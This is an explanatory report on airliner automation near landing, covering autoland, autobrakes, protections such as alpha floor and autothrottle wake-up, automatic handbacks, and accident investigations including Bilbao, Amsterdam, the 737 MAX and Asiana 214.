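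Boeing crews can see how much redundancy the autoland system has. According to Fly Away Simulation, a site for flight-simulator users, "LAND 3" on the 777 means that the system is fail-operational, "LAND 2" means that it is generally fail-passive, and "NO AUTOLAND" means that the crew should not count on an automatic landing. The indication can change during the approach if equipment fails.

The crew's response to such a change should depend on the *alert height*, commonly 100 or 200 feet. If a fail-operational system loses its redundancy above the alert height, the crew breaks off the approach or continues only under the rules for the lower capability. If the loss occurs below it, the landing continues, because the remaining equipment can complete it and a second failure in the next few seconds is very unlikely. The FAA's airworthiness circular requires the system to suppress the alert for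 a drop from fail-operational to fail-passive below this height. The designers thus decided in advance that the pilot is better off not knowing, since the alert could prompt an unnecessary go-around close to the ground. The system still alerts the pilot to faults that need the pilot's action.

Even with all this redundancy, the pilot remains part of the design. Under the FAA's 2018 criteria, an automatic landing should not need the pilot to intervene, but the crew must be able to, for instance if the aircraft is going to touch down beyond the proper zone. A manufacturer flies roughly 100 approaches for approval, and under the airworthiness circular up to 5 percent of those that get below 500 feet may end in a go-around because of failures or poor performance. In the circular's failure analysis, a landing counts as safe if the aircraft touches down between 200 and 3,000 feet past the start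 of the runway with its outer wheels within 70 feet of the centreline, which leaves at least 5 feet to the edge of a runway 150 feet wide.

### From touchdown to taxi speed

Touchdown triggers the ground spoilers and autobrake, which the pilot armed several minutes earlier. The spoilers rise when the wheels press on the runway or start to spin, and the autobrake then begins to slow the aircraft. On an Airbus, the extension of the spoilers starts the autobrake. If the crew forgets to arm the spoilers, the autobrake may therefore not start until the crew selects reverse thrust, which raises the spoilers.

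The autobrake aims for a rate of deceleration and not for a fixed brake pressure. On the A320, the low setting aims for 1.7 metres per second squared and the medium setting for 3. The distance needed to stop from a speed *v* at a deceleration *a* is

*d* = *v*² ÷ 2*a*

so an aircraft braking from 132 knots, or 68 metres per second, needs about 1,360 metres on low and 770 on medium, plus whatever it covers before the brakes take hold. Since the target is the total deceleration, reverse thrust does not normally shorten the stop. It takes over part of the work, and the autobrake eases off the wheels. If the pilot presses hard enough on the pedals, the autobrake disconnects and the pilot does the braking.

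Only the pilot can command reverse thrust, but interlocks block the reversers until sensors show that the aircraft is on the ground. This is the opposite of the usual relationship between pilot and machine.

Steering can still go wrong at this stage. Norden recounts an automatic landing by a crew practising the procedure at New York's Kennedy airport. The crosswind was about 22 knots, close to the aircraft's 23-knot limit, and at 500 feet the speed was still 23 knots above target. Just before the landing, another jet took off from the same runway and the localiser signal shifted slightly. The left wheels touched down a second before the right, and the ground spoilers rose. The autopilot then applied a lot of left rudder and the aircraft veered left. The crew pushed the right pedal all the way and disconnected the autopilot three seconds after the first touchdown, too late to avoid hitting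 two runway edge lights, though the only damage was scraped paint.

Norden advises pilots to take over decisively as soon as something goes wrong, and not to try to help the autopilot with the rudder. That is hard to do when the whole event lasts three seconds. He also describes a landing in Taipei where the aircraft touched down correctly but then wandered to either side during the rollout until the crew took over. He concludes that an automatic landing is not finished until the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed.

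### How often do airliners land automatically?

The usual estimate is that about 1 percent of flights land automatically, but the evidence for it is poor. The European Commission's research magazine gave that figure in 2019 "by some estimates" and linked to a website run by pilots. The linked page, Flight Deck Friend's *Can a Passenger Jet Land Automatically by Itself?*, puts the share at "probably" less than 1 percent and offers no data. Both sources therefore rest on the same informed guess. Airlines record the modes their aircraft use, so a proper count should be possible, but there seems to be no more recent figure.

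Norden reports that one European airline recorded 725 automatic landings in three years, or about two every three days. Five were unsuccessful, none with serious consequences, which gives a success rate of 99.3 percent. Without the airline's total number of landings, the count doesn't show what share were automatic.

The share is small, whatever the exact figure, because crews rarely choose autoland, not because few aircraft have it. Fog is the main reason to use it. Norden suggests others, such as a tired crew after a night flight, a low sun in line with the runway, or one pilot's incapacitation, when autoland could reduce the other pilot's work. But an automatic landing in good weather takes some care. Outside low-visibility operations, airports do not necessarily keep other aircraft and vehicles away from the transmitters, so the beams may waver. Crews also cannot use autoland when the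 crosswind exceeds its limits or on runways with poor ground equipment. According to Flight Deck Friend, many pilots also find it easier to land by hand than to watch the autopilot do it, because monitoring it takes so much vigilance.

### How much work does each arrangement leave for the pilot?

The idea that watching can be as hard as doing is one that Johnson's team at the Georgia Institute of Technology examined for NASA between 2006 and 2010. No pilots took part. The team built a computer model of the work in a 747-400 cockpit and flew it along an arrival into Los Angeles, from 31,000 feet down to 150. They compared four ways of dividing the work:

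- *Highly automated:* the controller's instructions go by data link straight into the flight management system, which guides the aircraft. No airliner worked this way at the time.
- *Mostly automated:* the same, except that the pilot receives the instructions and programs them.
- *Mixed:* the flight management system handles the route, and the pilot sets altitudes and speeds on the mode control panel.
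- *Mostly manual:* the pilot sets every target on the panel. The autopilot still moves the controls, so this is far from flying by hand.

The simulated pilot worked in one of three control modes. In the opportunistic mode it dealt only with what was immediately necessary, in the tactical mode it also made routine checks, and in the strategic mode it looked ahead for trouble as well. It could handle at most 3, 7 or 50 (in effect unlimited) actions at once. The four scenarios were a normal arrival, a late clearance to descend, an unexpected change of route and an unexpected tailwind. With three versions of each abnormal scenario, this made 360 simulated flights.

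| | Highly automated | Mostly automated | Mixed | Mostly manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot actions per flight, with no effective limit | 543 | 544 | 902 | 773 |
| Interruptions per flight | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| Functions the machine performs but the pilot answers for | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The mixed arrangement produced the most work because the pilot had to operate the panel, as in the mostly manual arrangement, and also check what the flight management system was doing with the route. Handing over one function out of several increased the pilot's total work. The same could happen in other systems that take over tasks one at a time, whether the pilot or the machine starts the change.

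The highly automated arrangement needed 30 percent fewer actions on average than the mostly manual one, but the difference was not statistically significant because the results varied so widely, with standard deviations of 327 and 577 actions. From this, Johnson also concludes that automation changed the nature of the work without reducing it, which goes a little too far. Much of the variation came from the control modes the team had set up, since a strategic pilot makes many more checks than an opportunistic one. Significance tests on a model like this are weak evidence of how real pilots differ. The change in the kind of work is clearer, because monitoring made up most of what the pilot did in the two automated arrangements. In a 1989 survey by the human factors researcher Earl Wiener, cited in the report, more than half of the pilots agreed that automation had not reduced their total workload.

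The interruptions were messages and alerts that arrived while the pilot was busy with a briefing or checklist. They came about once a flight in the mixed and mostly manual arrangements, and about once in five flights in the automated ones. The likely reason is that the flight management system held the planned speed more closely, so the request for more drag appeared less often.

The last row of the table concerns authority and responsibility. In the highly automated arrangement, the machine manages the vertical profile, the waypoints and the controller's messages, but the pilot is responsible for the result and so has to make extra checks, such as confirming the target altitude and checking the active waypoint. These checks increased with the number of functions mismatched in this way. The zero for the mostly manual arrangement depends on the assumption that a certified autopilot is itself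 responsible for holding a heading, a speed and a rate of descent, which not every captain would accept.

When overloaded, the simulated pilot dropped monitoring first, and in the opportunistic mode the checks caused by mismatched responsibility disappeared. The team had given monitoring a low priority in the simulation, so this result is an assumption rather than a discovery about pilots, though a reasonable one. If it holds, the arrangements that depend most on monitoring lose their safeguard when the pilot is busiest.

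No arrangement was best in every scenario. After a late clearance to descend, the aircraft spent over 40 percent longer away from its planned vertical path in the two automated arrangements than in the other two. The flight management system limited the rate of descent and the modelled pilot did not change the limit, whereas a pilot using the panel could dial in a steeper descent. In the tailwind, the two automated arrangements did better because the computer corrected the path continuously, while the pilot corrected it only at intervals.

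A crew would therefore benefit from changing the arrangement as conditions change, but it stayed the same throughout every simulated flight. Johnson proposes later work on pilots switching between arrangements, and on systems that choose one themselves based on the situation and some awareness of the pilot's state. The report also suggests that an aircraft could calculate these measures in flight, detect that another division of work would score better, and identify which one.

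## Which airliner systems act without being asked?

If the pilot of an Airbus A320 lets the speed fall too far on an approach, the engines automatically go to full thrust, even with the levers at idle and the autothrust (Airbus's name for the autothrottle) switched off. Nobody selects this function before the flight or arms it. Airliners have a handful of other systems that also act on a fixed rule, either to take over work from the pilot or to hand it back.

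### Keeping the wing from stalling

The extra thrust is triggered by the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Lift grows with this angle and with the square of the speed. An aircraft that slows by 10 percent keeps only 81 percent of its lift at the same angle (0.9² = 0.81). To stay on its path, it must raise its nose enough to increase that lift by about 23 percent (1 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 1.23). This works only up to a critical angle, beyond which the airflow breaks away from the wing and lift falls. The aircraft then stalls, and on final approach it may not have enough height to recover.

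On an Airbus, computers turn the pilot's sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Normally, pulling the stick back makes the aircraft curve upward more tightly. Once the angle of attack passes a threshold called alpha prot, the stick sets the angle of attack instead. If the pilot lets go, the computers hold the angle at alpha prot. If the pilot pulls all the way back, the computers let the angle rise to alpha max, slightly below the stall angle, and hold it there.

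*Alpha floor*, Airbus's name for the automatic thrust increase, triggers between those two angles. The autothrust engages, if it was off, and commands go-around thrust wherever the levers are. According to FlyByWire's *Alpha Floor and TOGA LK*, the annunciator shows "A.FLOOR" and the crew cannot re-engage the autopilot in this condition. Even after the angle of attack decreases, the thrust stays at the go-around setting until the pilot disconnects the autothrust.

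Both functions depend on *normal law*, the control rules the computers use when everything important is working. Below 100 feet on landing, the high-angle protection remains active but alpha floor does not, because speed should fall and the nose should rise in the flare, and a burst of full thrust would keep the aircraft off the runway. The thrust would probably also arrive too late to help. Certification rules base the climb from an abandoned landing on the thrust available eight seconds after the pilot moves the levers from idle, and an aircraft on the glideslope at 100 feet is 8.6 seconds from the ground.

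The A320, A330, A340, A350 and A380 families all have the two functions. The American regulator, the FAA, has had to write separate rules for them, including *Special Conditions* (2014) for the A350-900 and *Special Conditions* (2018) for the A330neo. In its 2024 conditions for the A321neo XLR, the FAA explained that its ordinary standards were written for simpler devices, such as the stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn of a stall, and the stick pusher, which pushes them forward. A stick pusher briefly overrides the pilot's control of the nose, so machine-initiated action near the stall is older than Airbus's computers. The A220, which Bombardier designed, has its own high-angle protection, covered by the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2015).

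### Firm limits, and limits a pilot can push through

A pilot cannot pull an Airbus in normal law past alpha max. Boeing's 777 has limits too, but the pilot can exceed them. If the aircraft gets too slow, the automatic trim stops trimming nose-up, so the pilot has to keep pulling on the control column to hold the nose where it is. The stick shaker operates before the stall, but a pilot who keeps pulling can still stall the aircraft. In a bank steeper than about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can hold the bank by force. The computers make these manoeuvres harder, but the pilot still decides, so by the six questions almost nothing passes to the machine.

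According to Airbus (2023), the protections are meant to give the best performance and control authority while minimising the risk of losing control or overstressing the aircraft. The practical argument for them is that they let pilots react faster. A pilot who meets a mountain or a sudden downdraught can pull the stick fully back at once and get nearly all the lift the wing can give, without feeling for the edge of the stall. Boeing's design principles for the 777 make the pilot the final authority for the operation of the aircraft. The argument for this is that pilots may face emergencies the designer did not foresee, in which bending the wings may be better than hitting a mountain.

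Airbus's firm limit depends on accurate sensors. If the vanes that measure the angle of attack freeze in place, the computers may push the nose down unnecessarily. Airbus's remedy is for the crew to switch off two of the three air data units, which takes the aircraft out of normal law and ends the protection. The crew has to diagnose the fault and remember this procedure, which is hard at 1,000 feet. Pilots can override Boeing's softer limit without such a procedure, but a startled pilot has to notice an unusual force on the controls and interpret it correctly.

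Airbus supplies the best-known figure in this argument. Its *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) says that flight envelope protections helped cut the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents by 90 percent compared with aircraft without fly-by-wire controls. The drop is so large that the protections very likely account for some of it, although the newer aircraft are also better in other ways. But the figure doesn't show whether Airbus's or Boeing's approach is safer. Airbus's *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* gives the same 90 percent as the difference between third- and fourth-generation jets, and Airbus's accident statistics put the Boeing 777 and 787 in the fourth generation alongside its own aircraft.

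MCAS, a function on the Boeing 737 MAX, trims the nose down at a high angle of attack without a command from the pilot. It played a part in two fatal accidents after takeoff. It works only with the flaps retracted, so it has no role late in an approach.

### Thrust that comes on by itself

On the 777 and 787, the counterpart to alpha floor is what pilots call autothrottle wake-up. According to the 777's manual, as a pilot quotes it in the forum post *777 THR mode logic*, the autothrottle activates itself when it is armed but not active and the speed falls close to the point where the stick shaker operates. With landing flaps set, this happens once the speed has stayed 8 knots below the reference landing speed for one second. If the reference speed is 132 knots, the autothrottle would activate at 124 and add thrust to return to the selected approach speed. The pilot can override it by holding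 the thrust levers or pressing the disconnect switch.

Like alpha floor, the wake-up does not work below 100 feet on approach. It also does not work in an autothrottle mode called HOLD, in which the motors that drive the thrust levers disengage and leave the levers where they are. The autothrottle goes into HOLD if the pilot pulls the levers back against the motors in certain descents, or if it reaches idle itself in flight level change mode. An article from Informa Markets notes that, paradoxically, an autothrottle the pilot has disconnected but left armed will wake up at low speed, while one that is still connected, in HOLD, will not. The article's writer, who took part in the official investigation of the 2013 Asiana crash at San Francisco, asked the head of 777 training at a large American airline how well pilots had understood this before the accident, and was told "not well understood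 at all". In 2010, an FAA test pilot with 500 hours on the 777 had been alarmed to find the same behaviour in a 787.

The wake-up is better classed as machine-initiated, although the pilot has technically armed it by turning on the autothrottle's arm switches. Crews turn those switches on before takeoff and normally leave them on for the whole flight, so that the autothrottle is ready for ordinary use. That is much weaker consent than arming the approach mode, when the pilot has one event in mind and expects it within minutes. A pilot who has disconnected the autothrottle has, if anything, asked for it to stay off.

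Airbus' *Digest of available enhancements* (2026) lists new flight guidance software for the A320 family that automatically engages the autothrust to slow the aircraft when it is flying too fast.

### Automatic escape from other traffic

TCAS, the collision warning system on airliners, first issues a traffic advisory to warn the crew that another aircraft is getting close. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, a command to climb, descend or level off. Under the usual procedure, which the airline trade association IATA recommends, the pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies the command by hand.

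Crews often respond incorrectly to resolution advisories. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* reports a 2021 study by the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol, in which crews responded correctly to 58.7 percent of all advisories but only 33.7 percent of commands to climb or descend. When crews responded incorrectly, they mostly followed the command but too weakly.

Airbus's answer is to let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre:

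1. The traffic advisory arms a TCAS mode, which appears on the annunciator.
2. The resolution advisory engages it, and the autopilot aims for a vertical speed 200 feet per minute inside the range that TCAS has marked as safe.
3. Once the other aircraft is clear, the autopilot climbs or descends at 1,000 feet per minute towards the altitude the pilot had selected before.

If the autopilot is off, the same mode only gives the pilot guidance to follow by hand. If it is on, the pilot can disconnect it at any point and fly the standard procedure. Crews left the autopilot on in 91 percent of these events, in a sample of more than 130,000 flights by A350s and A380s. Airbus takes this as a sign of confidence, and it probably is, but leaving the autopilot on is also the easier of the two approved procedures.

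*Link autopilot with ACAS (Airborne Collision Avoidance System)*, from SESAR JU, the European Union's air traffic research partnership, reports that the automatic response cut the delay to four seconds at most in a 2011 trial in Toulouse. Pilots are supposed to react within five seconds, so the function saves little time over a well-trained crew. The greater benefit is consistency, which SESAR JU expects to improve across the whole fleet if every aircraft has the function.

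All A350s and A380s have Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS, as do A320-family aircraft built since February 2017 and A330s built since April 2012. The A340 does not have it. In September 2021, the system was active on 33 percent of A330s and 31 percent of the A320 family, according to a reference article, *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*.

The function plays little part in the last stage of an approach, because TCAS gives no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet above the ground. Higher up on final approach, Airbus's procedure since May 2022 has required the crew to start a go-around themselves if they hear "CLIMB".

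The machine replaces the vertical path the pilot chose with one the pilot neither chose nor armed. For perhaps half a minute, it takes over choosing the vertical speed, which is one of the smaller tasks that make up flying. Whether this counts as a task passing to the machine is debatable, because the autopilot has the controls before and after. A related function, TCAS Alert Prevention, makes the autopilot level off more gently when traffic is near, to avoid setting off a resolution advisory. It changes only how the autopilot reaches the altitude the pilot selected.

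### Braking for the end of the runway

Airbus's Runway Overrun Prevention System intervenes less in the air than on the ground. *The Runway Overrun Prevention System* (Jacob, Lignée and Villaumé, 2009) describes the original version for the A380. At 500 feet, the system starts predicting where the aircraft will stop, using its weight, ground speed, flight path and the wind. If the predicted stop on a wet runway lies beyond the end, the display shows "IF WET: RWY TOO SHORT". If even a dry runway would be too short, the message becomes a warning, and below 200 feet a voice repeats it. The system does nothing else in the air, and the crew decides whether to go around.

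After touchdown the system keeps updating the prediction from the actual deceleration. An aircraft at 132 knots, or 68 metres per second, with 600 metres of runway left needs to slow at 68² ÷ (2 × 600), or about 3.9 metres per second squared. If the pilot has set the autobrake to 3, the aircraft would run off the end, so the system commands maximum braking, as strong as in a rejected takeoff. The crew must still select reverse thrust, and a voice repeats "MAX REVERSE!" until they do. Once the predicted stop is back on the runway, the braking returns to normal automatically, whereas after alpha floor the pilot has to restore normal thrust.

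Automatic maximum braking works only if the pilot has already selected the autobrake or a related mode that brakes for a chosen runway exit. The pilot can take over with the pedals, as with any automatic braking. According to Airbus' *ROPS Presentation to CAAC* (2013), only the A380 and A350 have this feature. On the A320 and A330, the system only alerts the crew, and Airbus says 35 percent of the A320 fleet and 22 percent of the A330 fleet have it.

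Regulators have required runway overrun alerts but not automatic braking. EASA estimated in its *Explanatory Note to Decision 2020/001/R* (2020) that alerting systems on new designs and newly built aircraft would prevent 13 accidents over 21 years. The British equivalent, the UK CAA's *CS 26 205 Runway overrun awareness and alerting systems*, calls for alerts in the air and on the ground, and permits automatic deceleration "at the option of the applicant". Manufacturers took longer than planned to develop even the alerts, and FlightGlobal reported that the European deadline for newly built aircraft would move from January 2025 to July 1, 2026. In July 2026, AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer's E2 Airliner by EASA* described another system that monitors the landing and alerts the crew.

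### The six questions applied

In all five main functions, the machine detects the need, makes the decision, and receives any control that is transferred. The functions differ on the other questions.

| | High-angle protection | Alpha floor | 777 and 787 autothrottle wake-up | Automatic collision avoidance | Automatic maximum braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a task pass? | Yes, control of the nose near the stall | Yes, thrust | Yes, thrust | In part, the choice of vertical speed | In part, the choice of how hard to brake |
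| Did the pilot arm it? | No | No | Only the autothrottle in general | No, the traffic advisory arms it | Only the autobrake |
| Can the pilot override it? | Not past the limit in normal law | Yes, by disconnecting the autothrust | Yes, with the levers or disconnect switch | Yes, by disconnecting the autopilot | Yes, with the brake pedals |
| When does it not act? | Outside normal law | Below 100 feet on landing, or outside normal law | Below 100 feet on approach, or in HOLD | Below about 1,000 feet, or with the autopilot off | In the air, or with the autobrake off |

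The last row matters most for landing. In the final 100 feet before touchdown, only the high-angle protection can still override the pilot.

### When the machine gives the work back

An autopilot can hand control back by disconnecting itself at any height, for a wide range of reasons. Airbus says most reported losses of the automatic flight system on older A320s came from a failure or reset of the flight management system. When that system failed, the autopilot, the autothrust and the flight director (the bars on the display that show a pilot how to steer by hand) all disconnected, even though the autopilot doesn't need the flight management system to hold a heading. They also disconnected if both computers that monitor the landing gear failed. Losing two of the three air data units had the same effect, because the autopilot needed two independent speeds to compare.

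When an Airbus autopilot disconnects involuntarily, a trumpet-like sound repeats, a red warning light comes on and the message "AP OFF" appears. The pilot takes the stick, sets a safe pitch and thrust, and silences the warning before dealing with the failure. Airbus thrust levers stay still while the autothrust varies the power, so if a fault disconnects the autothrust, thrust freezes at its last value until the pilot moves the levers. A chime sounds every five seconds as a reminder.

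Automation can also take over one task while handing another back to the pilot. When the A320's angle of attack passes alpha prot, the flight computers start limiting how far the nose can rise. The autopilot disconnects soon afterward, which returns the steering to the pilot.

*Loss of autoland capability* returns the landing to the crew before the automation has started it. The autopilot may still be flying well, but the crew can no longer count on it to land. On an Airbus, three clicks sound and the annunciator shows the lower capability. Below 200 feet, a red "AUTOLAND" light in front of each pilot comes on if, for example, the aircraft drifts too far off a radio beam or both autopilots disconnect. The crew must then go around unless they can see enough of the runway to land by hand. If they do land by hand, they have at most 17 seconds to adjust to flying manually.

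The least visible handback is a *reversion to simpler control laws*. FlyByWire's *Normal Law Protections in the A320* explains that the aircraft drops from normal to alternate law after certain double or triple failures, and to direct law after others. In alternate law the stick feels much the same, but the pilot has only a stall warning instead of stall protection. In direct law the stick moves the control surfaces directly and the pilot has to trim by hand. An A320 in alternate law also changes to direct law when the crew lowers the landing gear. A failure in the cruise can therefore lead to a second change during the approach, which the pilot triggers while preparing to land.

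The display marks these reversions with the words "PROT LOST" and, in direct law, "USE MAN PITCH TRIM". EASA now requires an alert whenever a new large aircraft enters a mode that significantly changes or degrades how it handles. The crew then has to fly more gently, keep the speed up and avoid the edges of the flight envelope, which the computers no longer protect. Airbus has developed a pitch limit for alternate law, but it works only with the flaps retracted. Airbus reports that 20 percent of the A320 fleet and none of the A330s have it.

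Judged by the fifth question, handbacks leave the pilot less choice than takeovers do. A pilot can cancel most takeovers with a switch or a pedal but cannot decline a handback, although the crew can sometimes re-engage the autopilot afterwards.

### Is a handback the safer default near the ground?

It makes sense to design automation to disconnect when its data may be wrong, because an autopilot with bad data can steer an aircraft into the ground, while the pilot can look out of the window. Fail-passive autoland works on this principle.

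But a failure usually causes the handback, so the pilot has to take over flying while also dealing with the fault. Airbus has spent years making its autopilots disconnect less often, which it says is meant to reduce workload and the risk of startling the crew. With the new software, the A320's autopilot stays engaged after the loss of the flight management system and of both landing gear computers. It also stays engaged after the loss of speed data, because the computers can estimate the aircraft's speed to within 15 knots by solving the lift equation for speed, using the aircraft's weight, its angle of attack and the load on its wings.

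What remains available then depends on how much has failed:

| Speed data left | What the autopilot can still do |
|---|---|
| One air data unit | Most functions, including a basic instrument approach, but no automatic landing |
| Only the estimated speed | The same approach, with the pilot selecting the modes, but no automatic landing |
| None | Hold level flight and a heading, with gear and flaps retracted |

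According to Airbus, the improvements cut losses of the autopilot after system failures by 70 percent and have reached 52 percent of the A320 fleet, 25 percent of A330s and 91 percent of A380s. A smaller change affects approaches without a glideslope. Some older A320 software discarded the planned descent path 50 feet below the minimum height for the approach, which could disconnect the autopilot just as the crew were deciding to go around. Airbus says a later version lets them keep it on.

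The rules for fail-operational autoland, which carries on after a fault below the alert height, also show that designers prefer to keep the automation flying near the ground when they can build in enough redundancy. Handing control back is safer if the automation's data has become unreliable and the pilot is ready, with hands on the controls and the runway in view, but it is probably more dangerous if the pilot is looking down at a failure message at 150 feet. An autopilot that continues with fewer functions, and alerts the pilot to this early, avoids much of the problem.

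### The count

This section has examined 13 functions on Airbus fly-by-wire aircraft and on the Boeing 777 and 787. They fall into these categories:

| Category | Functions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The machine takes over a task | High-angle protection, alpha floor, Boeing autothrottle wake-up, A320 autothrust engagement when too fast | 4 |
| The machine changes how it does a task it already has | Automatic collision avoidance, gentler levelling-off near traffic, automatic maximum braking | 3 |
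| The machine gives a task back | Autopilot disconnection, autothrust disconnection, loss of autoland capability, reversion to simpler control laws | 4 |
| The machine warns or resists, and the pilot decides | Runway overrun alerts, the 777's control forces | 2 |
| The machine acts on the pilot's condition | None | 0 |

The count leaves out four machine actions: stick pushers, MCAS, and the automatic flap and speed brake adjustments on some Boeing aircraft. It also understates handbacks, because it counts autopilot disconnection once, although at least six different faults can cause it.

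Eleven of the 13 systems act without the pilot asking at that moment, so machine-initiated change is not rare on airliners if systems that follow simple rules count. All eleven respond to the aircraft, its equipment or nearby traffic, and none measures whether the pilot is overloaded, asleep or unconscious. Emergency autoland systems can respond to an incapacitated pilot, but so far they are found on small aircraft.

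## What happened when automation acted unasked, or failed to act, near the ground?

An automatic function that follows a fixed rule can act at the wrong moment if its data are wrong or its designer did not foresee the situation. Both have happened on approach. Pilots have also started functions themselves, sometimes by mistake, and the automation then did something they did not expect or did nothing. Investigators have reconstructed several of these approaches almost second by second.

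### Idle thrust at 1,950 feet

On February 25, 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 was descending towards Amsterdam with the autopilot and autothrottle on. At 1,950 feet, one of its two radio altimeters began to read −8 feet. The autothrottle used that altimeter's reading, so it reduced thrust to idle, as it normally does just before touchdown. According to AVweb's *Faulty Altimeter Downed Boeing 737, Investigators Say*, the data recorder showed that the altimeter had malfunctioned twice before.

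The autopilot kept following the glideslope. With the engines at idle, it could do so only by raising the nose, which slowed the aircraft further. *Automation at Odds* (Lacagnina, 2010) describes three pilots in the cockpit: a captain acting as instructor, a first officer gaining experience on the route, and a safety pilot observing. They did not react to the falling speed until the stick shaker activated, just below 500 feet according to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 Feb 2009*. An aircraft descending at a normal rate takes about two minutes to cover the 1,450 feet in between.

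The Dutch Safety Board (2010) explained why the crew missed the fault. The controller had turned the aircraft in close to the runway without telling the crew to descend, so they had to join the glideslope from above. Pilots expect idle thrust when they do this, and the fault also produced idle thrust. The aircraft was still not stabilised at 1,000 feet, so the airline's procedures required a go-around, but the crew continued. They then performed the stall recovery incorrectly. The crash killed nine people and injured 120.

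Boeing and many airlines already knew about the altimeter problem but did not consider it a threat to safety, because every earlier crew had coped with it and most had not reported it. After the accident, the board urged Boeing to emphasise a procedure against using the autopilot and autothrottle for approach and landing with a faulty radio altimeter, but this procedure helps only a crew that has noticed the fault.

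### A protection that prevented the flare

The Turkish crew had time but did not notice the change. On February 7, 2001, the crew of an Iberia A320 landing at Bilbao noticed at once that something was wrong, but had about five seconds. CIAIAC's *Accident of aircraft Airbus A-320-214, registration EC-HKJ, at Bilbao Airport* (2006), the official Spanish report, gives this sequence:

1. At 400 feet, the crew disconnected the autopilot to land by hand, at night and in gusts.
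2. Between 200 and 100 feet, the aircraft met a growing tailwind and then an updraft. The pilot flying pushed the stick forward.
3. In the last five seconds, a downdraught cut the angle of attack by 5 degrees and another updraft raised it again. Both pilots pulled their sticks back to flare.
4. The high-angle protection activated and kept the nose from rising. A voice warned twice of the sink rate.
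5. Below 50 feet, the captain selected go-around thrust, too late for the engines to respond.
6. The aircraft hit the runway slightly nose down at 1,200 feet a minute, with a load of 4.75 times gravity.

The nose gear collapsed and the aircraft was beyond economic repair. Twenty-five people suffered injuries, all of them during the evacuation.

The aircraft was not close to a stall. With full flaps, the protection should activate at an angle of attack of 12 degrees, and the angle never exceeded 10. But this version of the software did not wait for the actual angle to reach the threshold. It used a forecast:

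anticipated angle = actual angle + *f* × (rate of change of the angle)

The factor *f* depended on how far back the stick was. It was 0 up to 5 degrees of stick, then rose steadily to 1 at 10 degrees and stayed there. Airbus had added this term to start the protection earlier if a pilot manoeuvred very aggressively. In the critical second, the angle was rising by an average of 3 or 4 degrees a second. An angle of 9 degrees rising at 4 degrees a second, with the stick well back, would count as 13 and trigger the protection.

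The two sticks on an Airbus are not connected, and the computers add their movements together. If one pilot pulls back by 6 degrees, *f* is 0.2 and the anticipated angle in the example is only 9.8 degrees. When both pilots do this, the sum of 12 degrees makes *f* equal to 1, so two moderate pulls have the same effect as one violent pull. CIAIAC concluded that the protection would probably not have activated if only one pilot had pulled.

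A pilot could end the protection only by pushing the stick forward, either by 8 degrees for a fifth of a second or by half a degree for more than half a second. Hardly any pilot would try this while sinking fast towards a runway. The software also lowered the nose when it detected a loss of speed, to damp a slow up-and-down oscillation. The investigators thought the tailwind might have triggered this just before impact.

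Airbus reproduced the landing in a simulation, which showed that the aircraft had behaved as designed. With older software that lacked the forecast term, the simulation did not reproduce the accident. The new software, mandatory by the end of 2002, removed the forecast term from the A320. Below 200 feet, it also let the protection end without the pilot pushing the stick forward, if the pilot was pulling only moderately and the angle of attack was at least 2 degrees below the threshold. The investigators knew of one earlier incorrect activation, on an A320 that landed short of its touchdown zone in Canada in 1999.

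### The Boeing 737 MAX

MCAS, the function that trims the nose down on the 737 MAX, contributed to the crashes of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, which killed 346 people. Both crashes happened after takeoff, but they show how a crew with only minutes to respond can fail to overcome a machine-initiated function.

In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues concentrate on the Lion Air crew, who did not know that MCAS existed. A faulty left angle-of-attack sensor set off the captain's stick shaker at takeoff. When the crew raised the flaps, they unknowingly armed MCAS, which used the same sensor and began to trim the nose down. The captain countered it 21 times with the trim switch on the control column, but never told the first officer about it. The first officer then took the controls but did not trim back enough,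 and the aircraft dived into the sea.

On a 737, pulling back on the column normally stops the electric trim from pushing the nose down. Boeing designed the system to disable this cutout while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work when the pilot was pulling. Pulling back therefore stopped nose-down trim from the autopilot but not from MCAS, and the pilot could not see which was trimming. Barshi and colleagues class this as a mode error, in which the user cannot tell what mode the system is in or what it will do next. But it is hard to blame the Lion Air crew for the error, because the designers had given them no way of knowing about the mode.

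Boeing changed MCAS before the aircraft began returning to service in November 2020. The system now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle gets too high, and cannot trim further than a pilot can counter with the column alone. Pilots also train for it in a simulator.

### A speed that nobody was controlling

The autothrottle at San Francisco did the opposite of the one at Amsterdam and stayed inactive when the pilots expected it to act. On July 6, 2013, an Asiana Boeing 777 was making a visual approach with the runway's glideslope out of service. The pilot flying had 43 flight hours in the 777, and an instructor and an observer were also in the cockpit. *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how the aircraft got too high after the crew agreed to keep 180 knots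 until five nautical miles from the runway.

To descend faster, the pilot selected flight level change, a mode in which the automation climbs or descends to the altitude set on the panel. That altitude was above the aircraft, so the automation began a climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle, which put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it does not move the levers. This happened at about 1,600 feet, according to UPI's *NTSB* (2013). None of the three pilots noticed the change to HOLD.

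At 500 feet, the speed was 137 knots, which was right for the approach, but it was falling quickly. The engines were at idle and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet a minute, so it would reach the ground in 25 seconds instead of the usual 43. Airline procedures required a go-around. The crew recognised the low speed and low path at about 200 feet but did not start a go-around until below 100. NTSB's *Operational Factors*, an investigator's presentation, records the instructor calling "speed" at 90 feet and 110 knots. By then the aircraft could no longer climb away. It struck the seawall before the runway, and three passengers died.

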